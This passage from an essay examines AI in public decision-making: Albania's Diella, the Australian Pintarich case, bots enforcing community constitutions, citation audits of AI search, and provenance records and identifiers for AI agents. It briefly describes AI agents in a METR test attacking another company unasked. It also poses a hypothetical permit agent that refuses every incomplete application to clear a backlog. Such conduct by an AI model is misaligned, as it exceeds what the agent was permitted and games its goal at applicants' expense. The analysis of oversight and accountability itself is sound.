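Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella. NOA's *Përfundon procesi për masat e AKSHI-t* (2025) reported that a special court placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest on 18 December 2025. Prosecutors accuse them of violating equal treatment in tenders and of taking part in a structured criminal group. Albeu's *VIDEO/ Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reported that Karçanaj, by then no longer director, was still reporting to prosecutors in November 2026. These remain accusations, and as Albeu describes them, they concern the handling of tenders, not Diella's software.

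The date for AI procurement stayed uncertain. In March 2026 Rama said the reform should be complete in 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). In May he said that Albanian experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and that the World Bank had approved them, so building could soon start. Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* also reports his remark that people might think Diella was asleep.

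Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported on 7 October 2026 that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, expected the use of AI in procurement to begin that autumn. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her aim as autumn of the following year, which would be 2027 if the notice dates from 2026.

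In November Rama told an audience in Paris that he was working on procurement carried out entirely by AI and very much hoped it would succeed, according to Java News' *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. Later that month he presented a new central purchasing system. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI would analyse risks and prepare documents for the system, that Diella would keep a virtual file on each business, and that work to set it up was beginning. Ibrahimaj and Rama may both have been right, since a program could start analysing risks in 2026 long before any program ran a whole tender.

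None of these reports names a tender that Diella decided or a bid that it rejected. A lack of press coverage is usually weak evidence, but a government that had announced an incorruptible minister would have had good reason to publicise the first contract Diella awarded. More than a year after the presentation, Rama was still describing AI-run procurement as a hope. Diella had therefore probably decided no tenders by then.

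The assistant on e-Albania has arguably done more official work than the minister. According to Reporter.gr, it helped people obtain public documents with electronic seals. A sealed birth certificate has legal effect, but the register entry determines its contents, so issuing one requires no discretion.

### Whether an AI minister would prevent corruption

In a speech shown on a screen in parliament, Diella's avatar said that it had no relatives to favour and no friends to give contracts to. This is a fair point about applying rules, because an official may bend a rule for a relative, which a program doesn't have. It does not cover the people who write the rules, such as those who decide that a program will score bids to repair a school out of 100 on price and on experience.

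| Company | Price | Experience | Total if price counts for 70% | Total if price counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 | 60 | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 |
| South | 70 | 90 | 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 90 = 76 | 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 90 = 80 |

The program calculates correctly both times, but North wins with the first weights and South with the second. Anyone who knew roughly what the companies would bid could pick the winner by choosing the weights. Albeu reports that prosecutors suspect AKSHI's former heads of something similar, favouring companies in tenders through unlawfully established criteria. A program that applied such criteria correctly would still choose the favoured company.

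In November 2026, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he also promised that losing bidders would be able to go through every page of the process by hand. That would make appeals easier if the pages showed who set the criteria and someone had the power to cancel the result.

The official's signature would add little if the official signed every award without reading it, like the nurse who injects whatever dose the screen shows. An Australian court has considered a related case, in which a letter sent in an official's name contained a message that no official had intended.

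### *Pintarich*: a letter without a decision

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest on late tax. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) recounts that his accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. After a telephone call, Celantano noted that Pintarich should pay the tax itself, $821,762.75, while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing so he could show his bank.

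On 8 December the office sent a letter in the name of a Deputy Commissioner, agreeing to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and stating that this "payout figure" included estimated interest. Celantano had typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. He did not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how it came to include the sentence about interest. Accountants Daily reported that the template did not let the officer change the text or the interest calculation. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then told him he still owed the interest, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only part of it.

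Pintarich argued that the office had already used the power to cancel the interest when it sent the letter, so it could not decide the matter again. All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle both the tax and the interest, but he lost by two to one.

The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached. Celantano had decided only to give Pintarich time to pay. He believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much interest, because an internal policy set a limit of $75,000 for officers at his level. His legal authority had no such limit, but his mistake helped to show that he had not decided to cancel the interest.

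The two-part test came from a refugee case with a different problem, in which a tribunal member had certainly reached a conclusion and the court had to decide when it became final. The majority thought the test described decisions in general. Justice Kerr, who dissented, agreed that it described what usually happens but did not agree that every decision must fit it. Judges sometimes word orders in ways they did not mean, and those orders stand until someone corrects them.

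Kerr proposed asking instead whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, was doing his ordinary job and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. He also noted that the bank had relied on the letter when it lent money. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such cases would probably be rare. Kerr doubted this, because departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

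The majority's rule protects the public from faulty software. If every letter counted as a decision, one bad template could cancel interest for thousands of taxpayers before anyone noticed. But the law has other ways to correct mistakes. The tax office could have argued that it had made a decision but that the decision was invalid, and Kerr noted that it chose not to. His test seems fairer to the taxpayer, who can read the letter but can't know what the officer was thinking. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. The Tax Institute (2018), which reported the refusal, found the debate intellectually engaging but of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

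In *Pintarich*, a person used a computer and produced the wrong letter, so the case did not directly settle what happens when a program is meant to decide. Its reasoning could still matter for configuration D, which grants and refuses permits with no official involved. If a decision needs an authorised person's mental process, and no statute provides otherwise, neither the model's "granted" nor its "refused" is a decision. A resident whose permit was "granted" might build her garage and learn later that nobody had permitted it. If it was "refused", she would have no refusal to appeal against and might have to ask a court to make the city decide.

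Showing that the model has something like a mind would not help her. A functionalist might say that configuration D goes through a mental process of its own before it writes "granted", but the majority was looking for a conclusion reached by someone with power under the statute. Like the dog catcher, a program lacks that power however thoughtful it is, unless the statute gives it.

### What legislation can change

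Lawmakers can remove the difficulty by passing a statute that gives a program's output the status it lacks. Kerr cited Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which already let computer programs make decisions that count as those of a government agency. Under such a provision, nobody has to look for a mental process behind each registration. An ordinary program from 2011 could make such decisions without being an agent in any of the senses discussed so far.

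A provision that treats a program's output as an official's decision is easier to defend for business names than for interest on unpaid tax. Whether two company names are identical is nearly a factual question, but whether it would be fair to excuse a taxpayer from interest because of his divorce is not. If lawmakers declared a program's answer to the second question to be the Commissioner's judgement, the answer would be binding, but they would still need some other assurance that someone or something had properly considered the taxpayer's reasons.

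Later Australian legislation takes a partly different approach by requiring disclosure. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 will require the organisations it covers, including most federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs that make, or substantially help to make, decisions with significant effects on people. Someone like Pintarich will then be able to learn that a program may be involved in his case, but the Act does not specify whether a letter that the program produces counts as a decision.

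### Constitutional agents

In an online community, a decision can take effect without legal status. If a bot with administrator powers suspends a member's account, she cannot post, even if she or a judge thinks the bot had no authority to suspend it. Schneider proposes constitutional agents, bots that apply a constitution written in ordinary language, as a way to put this technical power under the community's control.

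Schneider wants to solve a problem he calls "implicit feudalism". Running a server takes expertise, so the people who run it, or their employers, hold most of the power, and members usually cannot vote them out. Democratic communities can have this problem too. At Social.coop, a cooperative that runs a server for the social network Mastodon, the technical team is supposed to carry out what the members decide, but Schneider says it sometimes does so very slowly or not at all.

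He sorts the parts of any system of government into deterministic and nondeterministic mechanisms. A deterministic mechanism follows strict instructions and gives the same output for the same input, like a rule that 51 per cent of the vote wins. A nondeterministic one relies on judgement, like a court or an emperor. On the discussion site Reddit, human moderators decide policy and settle disputes, while a program called Automod applies the fixed rules they write.

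Schneider had long wanted each community to run on a deterministic program to which members could add modules, such as a referendum or a committee chosen by lot. A vote to remove an administrator would then remove her automatically. But such systems were hard to build, and few communities adopted them. People also found ways to exploit the literal wording of the rules, and complicated modules could give power back to the technical experts who understood them.

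Two developments made him reconsider. Anthropic chose to guide its Claude models with a long, readable essay rather than a list of commands, and users of the software OpenClaw were letting AI agents manage their computers from ordinary instructions, sometimes with disastrous results. A constitutional agent would combine the two. A large majority of members could have the power to override the agent, and a platform could set limits on every community's constitution.

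Schneider's classification mixes whether a program gives the same answer every time with whether people can predict that answer from its rules. If the bot's operator made it always choose the most probable token, it would treat identical cases identically, but members might still not know beforehand whether it would call a sarcastic post "hostile". To know how the rules apply to her, a member needs to be able to predict the bot's decision from the constitution. Schneider also lists US presidential impeachment as deterministic, although only the counting of votes is fixed, and members of Congress use their judgement when they vote.

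The distinction is still useful for deciding which tasks to give the bot. Suppose a constitution requires a two-thirds majority for an amendment, and 60 of 91 voters are in favour. That is 65.9 per cent, so the amendment fails. Ordinary software should do that sum, because it requires no judgement and a language model can get it wrong. The same constitution might allow suspensions for "persistent hostility". A fixed list of banned words would miss polite cruelty and punish people who quoted an insult to complain about it.

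Schneider himself writes that models carry biases from their training and design, and that he has not considered them trustworthy enough for governance. Research by Metagov, a group he works with, suggests that AI may only shift effort from running the community to managing the bots. He hopes that a well-written constitution could compensate for a model's biases. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because the same model has to interpret the constitution. For example, a clause against bias will help a model that tends to read one dialect as rude only if the model can recognise that reading as biased.

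The server's owner would still hold power, because someone can still edit the bot's instructions, replace the model or switch it off. The members would be better protected if changing the bot required several people to agree, but those people would then be part of the government too.

### Danaher on algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher worries about public decisions even when the software makes them well. In "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), he took up a word that the sociologist A. Aneesh had used for the organisation of work through software, and applied it to government that relies on algorithms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

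1. A public procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Heavy reliance on complex algorithms reduces people's ability to do either.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the procedure's legitimacy, even if it leads to better decisions.

Danaher modelled his argument on David Estlund's discussion of rule by experts. Estlund argued that knowing the right answer does not give someone the right to impose it, and Danaher thought the same held for an accurate program. He considered resisting such systems and finding ways to live with them, for instance by helping people follow what the programs do. He was pessimistic about both, because resistance would give up real benefits and the systems could become too complex for people to follow.

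The first premise may be too strong. Few residents understand how their city sets building rules, and most take no part in setting them, but they seldom consider their permits illegitimate for that reason. It may be enough that elected officials chose the procedure and that someone can examine and overturn a particular result. Diella's critics could accept this weaker premise and still object, because the government announced Diella as minister for tenders before explaining who would supervise the system.

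### Lazar on power

In "Automatic Authorities" (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar uses the title phrase for automated systems through which some people exercise power over others by determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options are. These can include search engines and the systems that rank posts on social networks, as well as welfare systems. Lazar does not think such power is always bad, but he argues that it needs a good purpose, a proper procedure and the right person or body to hold it, and that a good purpose does not make up for the lack of the other two.

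Rama's case for Diella is mostly about purpose, since he promises honest tenders, and his promise of manual checks is about procedure. Neither addresses who should hold the power, and calling the program a minister makes that question harder to see. If the government writes the criteria and an agency can change the software, they hold the power that Diella appears to have. A company that runs a social network is in a similar position when its ranking program hides a post.

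Lazar's account involves agents, because he understands power as some agents' ability to shape other people's lives. But those agents can be the people and organisations behind the system, and the system itself may not be an agent.

### Governing without an agent

Fixed rules in software can govern people. When Automod removes a post because it contains a banned link, it applies a rule to a particular person's conduct and enforces the result. It does this without planning, and would continue even if the moderators forgot why they had banned the link. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in 1999 that code regulates behaviour much as law does, and sometimes more effectively, because users often cannot do what the code does not allow, even though they could break a law.

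Automod gets its authority from the moderators, so someone might say that only the moderators govern and Automod is their instrument. But a human clerk's authority also comes from others, and people still say that the clerk applies the rules. If applying and enforcing binding decisions is enough for governing, as in the definition of a governance agent used here, a system can govern without pursuing a goal. The word "agent" in that phrase then means only that the system acts for someone or does something. It does not imply that the system plans or wants anything.

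Whether the system is an agent in the fuller sense still affects how it may go wrong. Automod will wrongly remove a post that quotes a banned link as a warning, but anyone who reads the rule can foresee the mistake. Suppose the city puts configuration D in an agent loop, lets it write to applicants and investigate their claims, and tells it to clear the backlog. It could then refuse every incomplete application because that is quicker than asking for what is missing. Each refusal would carry the city's authority, even though no official had chosen that policy.

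## Whether a record of origin makes a system more of an agent

If configuration D began refusing every incomplete application, the city would want to know which program had done it, under which rules and on whose instructions. It could find out only from a record of origin, or provenance. Such a record is either a citation, which shows where the content of an answer came from, or an action record, which shows who or what did something.

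Some engineers think that records of a system's actions affect whether it can be more than a tool. *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a proposal for giving AI agents verifiable identities, argues that agents without traceable accountability must either operate as "downgraded tools" or risk abuse in the real world. If so, a better record might turn a tool into an agent. That argument is harder to make for citations, which are also often wrong.

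### Audits of citations

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to four AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human annotators judged the answers on citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of statements about the world that their citations fully support. Precision is, roughly, the share of citations that support the statements they accompany.

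Suppose configuration B gives the resident three sentences. The first states the height rule and has two correct links. The second gives the office's opening time as eight but links to a page that lists it as nine. The third states that most permits take a week and has no link. Recall is 1/3, because the links fully support only one sentence, and precision is 2/3, because two of the three links are correct.

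The four engines averaged 51.5 per cent recall and 74.5 per cent precision. One answer claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, but the NASA page it cited said only that researchers had used the telescope to confirm such a planet for the first time. Precision was lower where annotators found the answers more useful, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant.

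CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a different task, which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University set in February 2025. Researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles and asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. They checked whether each tool found the right article, publisher and address.

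The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. Grok 3's answers to 200 queries included 154 citations that led to error pages. The researchers ran each query only once and acknowledge that people may not normally use the tools this way.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested AI assistants on more ordinary questions, such as why the United States had bombed Yemen. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant sourcing problem in 31 per cent of the answers, meaning that the source did not support the claim, that the answer had no source, or that it described its sources wrongly or in a way nobody could check.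 Gemini had such problems in 72 per cent of its answers, ChatGPT in 24 per cent, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15 per cent each.

The three audits counted different things, so their rates do not show a trend. The BBC compared its own results with an earlier round and found that the share of answers with any significant problem had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 round appears to have followed. Companies have since replaced many of the models, so today's rates could be quite different.

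### Whose answer it is

Configuration B makes claims of its own even when its citations are correct. When it cites the city's height rule and tells the resident that she needs a permit, the system itself is claiming that the rule applies to her. If she had asked about a shed, that claim would be wrong, and the mistake would be the system's.

People do not always assign errors this way. The EBU cites separate BBC research in which 42 per cent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Publishers therefore have reason to worry about these errors, even though they did not make them. In one case, Gemini attributed a remark to Radio France and linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. *The Telegraph* had not made the claim, though a reader might have concluded from the link that it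 had.

Even a correct citation may not show how the system arrived at its answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, call a citation a "declared" link because the system itself reports it. A model can cite a passage it did not use. Configuration B, for example, might answer from what it learned in training and then attach a rule that happens to agree. The resident can still check the answer against the rule, which may be all she needs, but an engineer who wants to know why the model gave that answer needs other evidence.

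Good citations therefore make an answer easier to check without making the system more of an agent. If anything, the engines that copied most closely were nearer to configuration A, which only looks things up.

### Recording an action

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, is the usual starting point for action records. It has three basic categories. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a car. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity's existence or for what another agent does. The standard names three common types of agent: people, organisations and software agents. It defines a software agent as "running software".

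Three relations connect agents to the rest of the record. Attribution links an entity to an agent, association links an activity to an agent, and delegation links one agent to another on whose behalf it acted. In a simplified form of the standard's notation, the record of one refused garage permit might look like this:

| Line of the record | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `entity(application)` | There is an application |
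| `entity(rules)` | There are permit rules |
| `entity(refusal)` | There is a refusal |
| `activity(assessment)` | An assessment took place |
| `used(assessment, application)` | The assessment used the application |
| `used(assessment, rules)` | The assessment used the rules |
| `wasGeneratedBy(refusal, assessment)` | The assessment produced the refusal |
| `agent(D, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])` | Configuration D is a software agent |
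| `agent(office, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])` | The permit office is an organisation |
| `wasAssociatedWith(assessment, D)` | D bears some responsibility for the assessment |
| `wasAttributedTo(refusal, D)` | D bears some responsibility for the refusal's existence |
| `actedOnBehalfOf(D, office, assessment)` | D carried out the assessment for the office |

The last line does not divide the responsibility between D and the office. W3C gives the example of a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a head of department, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the record does not specify how much responsibility each one bears.

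*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents. Its example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the results of several possible settings, another program scores them, and a language model picks one. Each choice influences the next, so one mistake can affect many layers. With the record, an engineer could trace a bad choice back to the prompt, the model's response, the scores and the sensor readings, or forward to the layers it affected. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so Souza and colleagues demonstrated these searches on a workflow that imitated the printing process.

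### Identifiers and delegation

The record of the refusal works only if "D" always refers to the same thing. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes unique identifiers that would link an action to an AI agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the organisation that runs it). *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares such an identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance and accident history. An AI system's ID could similarly be used to look up its safety certificates and earlier incidents.

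Chan and colleagues give IDs to "instances", each of which is roughly one user's conversation with a system. Regenerating a reply creates a new instance. *Binding Agent ID* instead treats the program's code as the identity. Suppose configuration D handles 200 applications, each in a separate conversation. It would count as 200 things under the first method and one under the second. An applicant who wants to complain needs to identify one conversation, whereas an engineer looking for a fault needs to identify the program, so the office might reasonably record both without deciding whether either is a single self.

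An ID is also useful only if people can rely on it. Chan and colleagues describe three kinds of attack, in which someone alters an ID on its way to the recipient, forges one in the name of a trusted organisation, or attaches a genuine one to a different system. A fraudster could use the last method to make a fake refusal appear to come from configuration D.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add proof of permission through a scheme with three digital credentials, one for the user, one for the agent and one for what the user has allowed the agent to do. When configuration C contacted the land register, the register could check that C was an AI agent, was acting for this resident and had permission to look up her plot. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) gives a sample credential for an email assistant. It names the model,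 its provider, the instance and the user, and permits the assistant to read and draft emails but not to send them.

Such proposals are ahead of everyday practice. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no widely deployed credential carries a delegation chain that others can verify. OAuth, a common system for letting one program use a person's account with another, is designed for a person who is present to consent and delegates only once. An AI agent may act hours later and pass part of the job to another service. Developers often let the agent reuse the person's credential, which makes its actions look like hers, or give it a key that grants far more access than it needs. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) presents a research system that carries a user's signed authorisation from one call to the next, through to billing, so the problem is not purely technical.

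Many logs also leave out what an investigator would need. ISACA, an association for information systems auditors and managers, points out that a saved question and answer are only a transcript. Suppose a company's AI assistant correctly tells an employee what the executives earn. The transcript would not show whether she had permission to see the data or whether the software had checked. Whoever holds a log may also be able to change it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing AI agents and found little reporting of protection against later changes. If the resident challenged her refusal, she would have to trust a log kept by the city she was complaining about.

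### How a record might increase agency

The argument that better records make a system more of an agent has four steps:

1. An agent is something to which people can attribute acts, and which they can later hold to those acts.
2. Without a record, nobody can tell whether two acts came from the same system.
3. A reliable record ties the acts to one lasting thing that people can track, correct and sanction.
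4. The record therefore makes that thing more of an agent.

Suppose configuration D wrongly refuses permits for 40 garages on farmland, where the rules require none. IDs let the office find all 40 refusals instead of treating them as separate complaints. The office can then reopen the cases, correct D's instructions, take away D's power to refuse farmland applications, and check the next month whether the correction worked. D now looks to everyone involved much more like an official with a record of service.

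*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also says that IDs would let people act against the particular agents that cause harm, and compares them to the process IDs in an operating system. The comparison supports the practical benefit but weakens the argument about agency, because an operating system gives a process ID to every running program, even a simple clock.

### Who puts the agent into the record

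Configuration D appears as an agent in the permit record because whoever wrote the record listed it as one. In Souza and colleagues' software, a program creates an "AIAgent" entry at start-up and gives it an identifier and a name, without any test of whether the system pursues a goal.

The standard's designers intended this. In an email to the working group, the computer scientist Yolanda Gil (2011) proposed avoiding words such as "causing" and "initiating" in the definition of an agent, because a data file can also cause things to happen. Under her proposal, something is an agent if someone can assign it some responsibility. She was willing to assign some to software, and gave the example of saying that Word was responsible for crashing a laptop.

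The office could also describe the same refusal without a software agent. The standard lets an agent follow a "plan", an entity that represents steps towards a goal, and does not restrict what a plan can be. The office could therefore list configuration D's program as its plan and itself as the only agent. Both records would be valid and would describe the same application, assessment and refusal, so listing a software agent cannot show that D is an agent in any sense beyond the standard's own.

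Better logging would not remove this difficulty. Wang and colleagues point out that a log can show that a system produced a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it. The office could test this by running the application again with another model. If the other model granted the permit, D's part in the refusal mattered. But if a different rulebook also led to a permit, the rulebook mattered too, and nobody would call a rulebook an agent.

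### Cameras and burglars

A digital camera can store its model, serial number and the time in every photograph. The C2PA technical standard lets people make verifiable claims about where an image came from. If a batch of cameras has a fault, the manufacturer can trace, recall and repair them. People can then track and correct the camera as a lasting object, but this doesn't make it any more of an agent.

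A defender of the argument could reply that nobody can sanction a camera. A sanction differs from a repair because it is meant to give someone a reason to behave differently. A speeding fine gives a driver such a reason, whereas new brakes only change the car. That is a good distinction, but it makes the argument depend on how the system responds rather than on the record. Taking away configuration D's power to refuse is closer to a repair unless the prospect of losing that power affects what D does. To test this, the office could tell D that wrong refusals will lead to suspension and see whether D checks farmland cases more carefully. Even if it does, D might only be treating the warning as an instruction to take care.

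People can also be agents without leaving any record. A burglar who wears gloves and avoids the cameras has still planned the burglary and carried it out. If the police later find his fingerprint, they can hold him responsible, but the fingerprint does not make him more of an agent.

### Records that lead back to people

A full record of the farmland refusals would include not only configuration D but also the company that trained the model, the employee who wrote D's instructions and the officials who let D decide alone. In *Pintarich*, the tax office's letter carried a Deputy Commissioner's name, but a full record would also have included the officer who entered the details and whoever wrote the template. One might conclude that software seems to act only when the record is incomplete.

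This is often a good reason to extend the record, but the software could still be an agent. A full record of a human clerk's refusal also leads to her manager, the council and the people who wrote the rules, and she is still an agent. W3C's delegation relation keeps both parties in the record because the delegator and the delegate each have some responsibility.

Sometimes the record may lead only to people who did not choose what happened. The AI agents that METR investigated attacked another company during a test. A complete log would identify the people who started the test, but according to METR, they had not asked for the attack. Investigators would still have to examine how the agents came to attack the company.

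### Being an agent and being treated as one

The city can treat configuration D as an agent for practical reasons. It could give D a number, put that number on every refusal, keep a file of complaints and suspend D if too many of them succeed. Councils could do much the same for lifts by registering each one and having an inspector take unsafe ones out of service. Having a number doesn't affect whether D pursues a goal, which depends on how D behaves when its circumstances change.

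The two are harder to separate on Fenoglio's view that agency is a standing people give one another. But a number alone would not give D that standing, because when the resident uses the number to complain, the city, not D, has to reply.

A record can increase a system's agency in one way, by becoming part of the system. Suppose the office gives configuration D the list of its 40 overturned refusals, and D consults the list before deciding new cases. D then has a memory of its past decisions and can adjust to how they turned out, which would count towards agency under several of the definitions discussed earlier. If the list were instead kept in the office's archive, where D could not read it, it would not change what D can do.

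## Whether being readable makes a system more of an agent

Once configuration D has the list of its overturned refusals, its verdicts are also easier to understand. An official who reads the list can see why D stopped refusing garages on farmland. Philosophical arguments conflict on whether being easier to understand makes D less of an agent or more of one, partly because "readable" has several meanings.

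### Three kinds of legibility

A system may be legible because people can see the process that produces its behaviour, because it behaves predictably, or because it states reasons for what it does. It can have one of these kinds of legibility without the others.

| Example | Visible mechanism | Predictable behaviour | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock in a glass case | Yes | Yes | No |
| Roulette wheel | Yes | No | No |
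| Reliable friend | No | Yes | Yes |
| Configuration D with its parameters published | Only as billions of numbers | Mostly | Yes |

Predictability alone is weak evidence of agency, since the clock and the friend are both predictable. The basis of the prediction matters more. People can predict the clock from its gears, and the friend's arrival from her concern for keeping promises. This is why MacDermott and colleagues' measure goes up when a goal helps to predict behaviour. Visible mechanisms and stated reasons are harder to assess, and they seem to have opposite effects.

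### The matchbox machine

In 1961 the computer scientist Donald Michie described Menace, a machine that learned to play noughts and crosses. It consisted of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it might face, with coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator found the box for the current position, drew a bead at random and made the move that its colour represented. After a loss, the operator threw away the beads that Menace had used. After a draw, the operator returned each bead to its box with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more.

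Suppose a box starts with four beads for each of three moves, so the chance of playing in the centre is one in three. Menace plays there, and the game ends.

| Result | Beads for the centre | All beads in the box | Chance of playing in the centre next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 7 | 15 | 47% |
| Draw | 5 | 13 | 38% |
| Loss | 3 | 11 | 27% |

After enough games, Menace stops losing.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, use Menace to show how agency depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. A car's owner might look at where she keeps it and whether it has an alarm, while a mechanic might look at the engine and the paint. Floridi and Sanders require an agent, at the chosen level, to be interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside stimulus)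 and adaptable (its experience can change the rules by which it changes state).

Someone who watches a single game can see that Menace is interactive and autonomous, but not that it learns. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so its rule for choosing moves appears to change, and at this level Menace is an agent. Someone who can also look inside the boxes and read the operator's instructions finds that Menace has followed the same rule throughout, which is to draw a bead and then add or remove beads according to the result. Only the number of beads has changed. At this level Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

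Configuration D gives the same result. A resident who sees only the verdicts will think the program has changed how it treats farmland, while an official who can see the list knows that only the input has changed.

Floridi and Sanders think the level that leaves out the code is appropriate for most commercial software, because users can't access the code. An email filter that learns what its user regards as junk is therefore an agent at the user's level. They think some levels suit a given purpose better than others. Even so, their account has the odd consequence that if a company published the filter's code, the filter would no longer be an agent at the level that now suited its users, although it would sort their email exactly as before.

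Programmers can always see the code they write. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) replies to Floridi and Sanders with designers in mind, and uses the same levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents.

### Knowing how something works

Dennett's intentional stance leads to a similar argument. People have less reason to explain a thing by its beliefs and desires once they understand its design. Someone might say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, then stop saying so after seeing the metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a switch. If being an agent depends only on how useful it is to describe a thing this way, making its mechanism visible can make it less of an agent.

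The usual reply is that understanding a person's brain would not stop her from being an agent. Suppose neuroscientists could trace every signal in the resident's brain, along with the rules by which her experiences strengthen some connections and weaken others. They might find that the rules of learning never change, as with Menace, but that would not show that she doesn't want a garage. Floridi and Sanders could answer that there are no agents at the level of brain signals, only at the level of people. But then the fact that Menace isn't an agent when its boxes are open doesn't distinguish machines from people.

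What people find in a system matters more than whether they can look inside. In the eighteenth century, audiences watched a machine called the Mechanical Turk play chess. A proper search would have revealed an agent, the human player hidden in the cabinet. The householder's discovery counts against agency because a bending strip explains everything the thermostat does, and more simply than a desire for warmth would.

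Menace falls somewhere between the two. The beads show which moves are likely, but there are so many for the centre because playing there has led to wins. If the players agreed that three in a row now loses, and the operator rewarded Menace accordingly, the beads would gradually shift towards moves that avoid it. By the test in *Discovering Agents*, Menace and its operator together would count as an agent, whether or not anyone looked into the boxes.

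The argument from visible mechanisms also has little force against today's language models. A developer can publish every parameter, but nobody can work out a model's next decision just by reading them.

### Reasons that someone can challenge

Someone is answerable for an action if others can sensibly ask her to justify it and criticise her reply. A river is not answerable for flooding a field, although a geologist can explain the flood. Answerability requires less than moral agency, which, as Brey (2014) explains, is usually defined to include an ability to reason about right and wrong. A chess player can be answerable for sacrificing her queen even if nothing moral depends on it.

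The philosopher Philip Pettit sees people as agents that others can talk to and hold to their word. In *The Birth of Ethics* (2018), he distinguishes three ways of speaking about one's own mind, which differ in the excuses they leave open to the speaker. Suppose a woman does not turn up to help her neighbour move house.

| What she had said | Can she say she misread her own mind? | Can she say she changed her mind? |
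|---|---|---|
| A report: "From what I can tell about myself, I'll probably come" | Yes | Yes |
| An avowal: "I intend to come" | No | Yes |
| A pledge: "I promise to come" | No | No |

Her neighbour has better grounds for relying on her because she has given up excuses. Her words show the neighbour a state of mind she already had, and they also give her something to live up to. Pettit applies the idea to organisations too, since a company can make commitments through its representatives and then keep or break them.

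If Pettit is right, stating reasons could make a system more of an agent in a way that displaying its mechanism could not. Suppose configuration D tells the resident that it refused her garage because her house is in the conservation area. That gives her a claim to challenge, and she replies with a map showing that the house is outside the area. If D withdraws its refusals when objections are sound and maintains them when they are not, its stated reasons have some control over its decisions. If it gives in to any confident objection, or produces a new reason whenever someone refutes the old one, it is only writing text that resembles a justification. The office could test this by sending D a mixture of good and bad objections.

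Passing the test would show that D responds to reasons, which is less than Pettit has in mind. The neighbour can rely on the woman's promise partly because breaking it would damage her reputation. D has no reputation to protect, unless its designers build something like one.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

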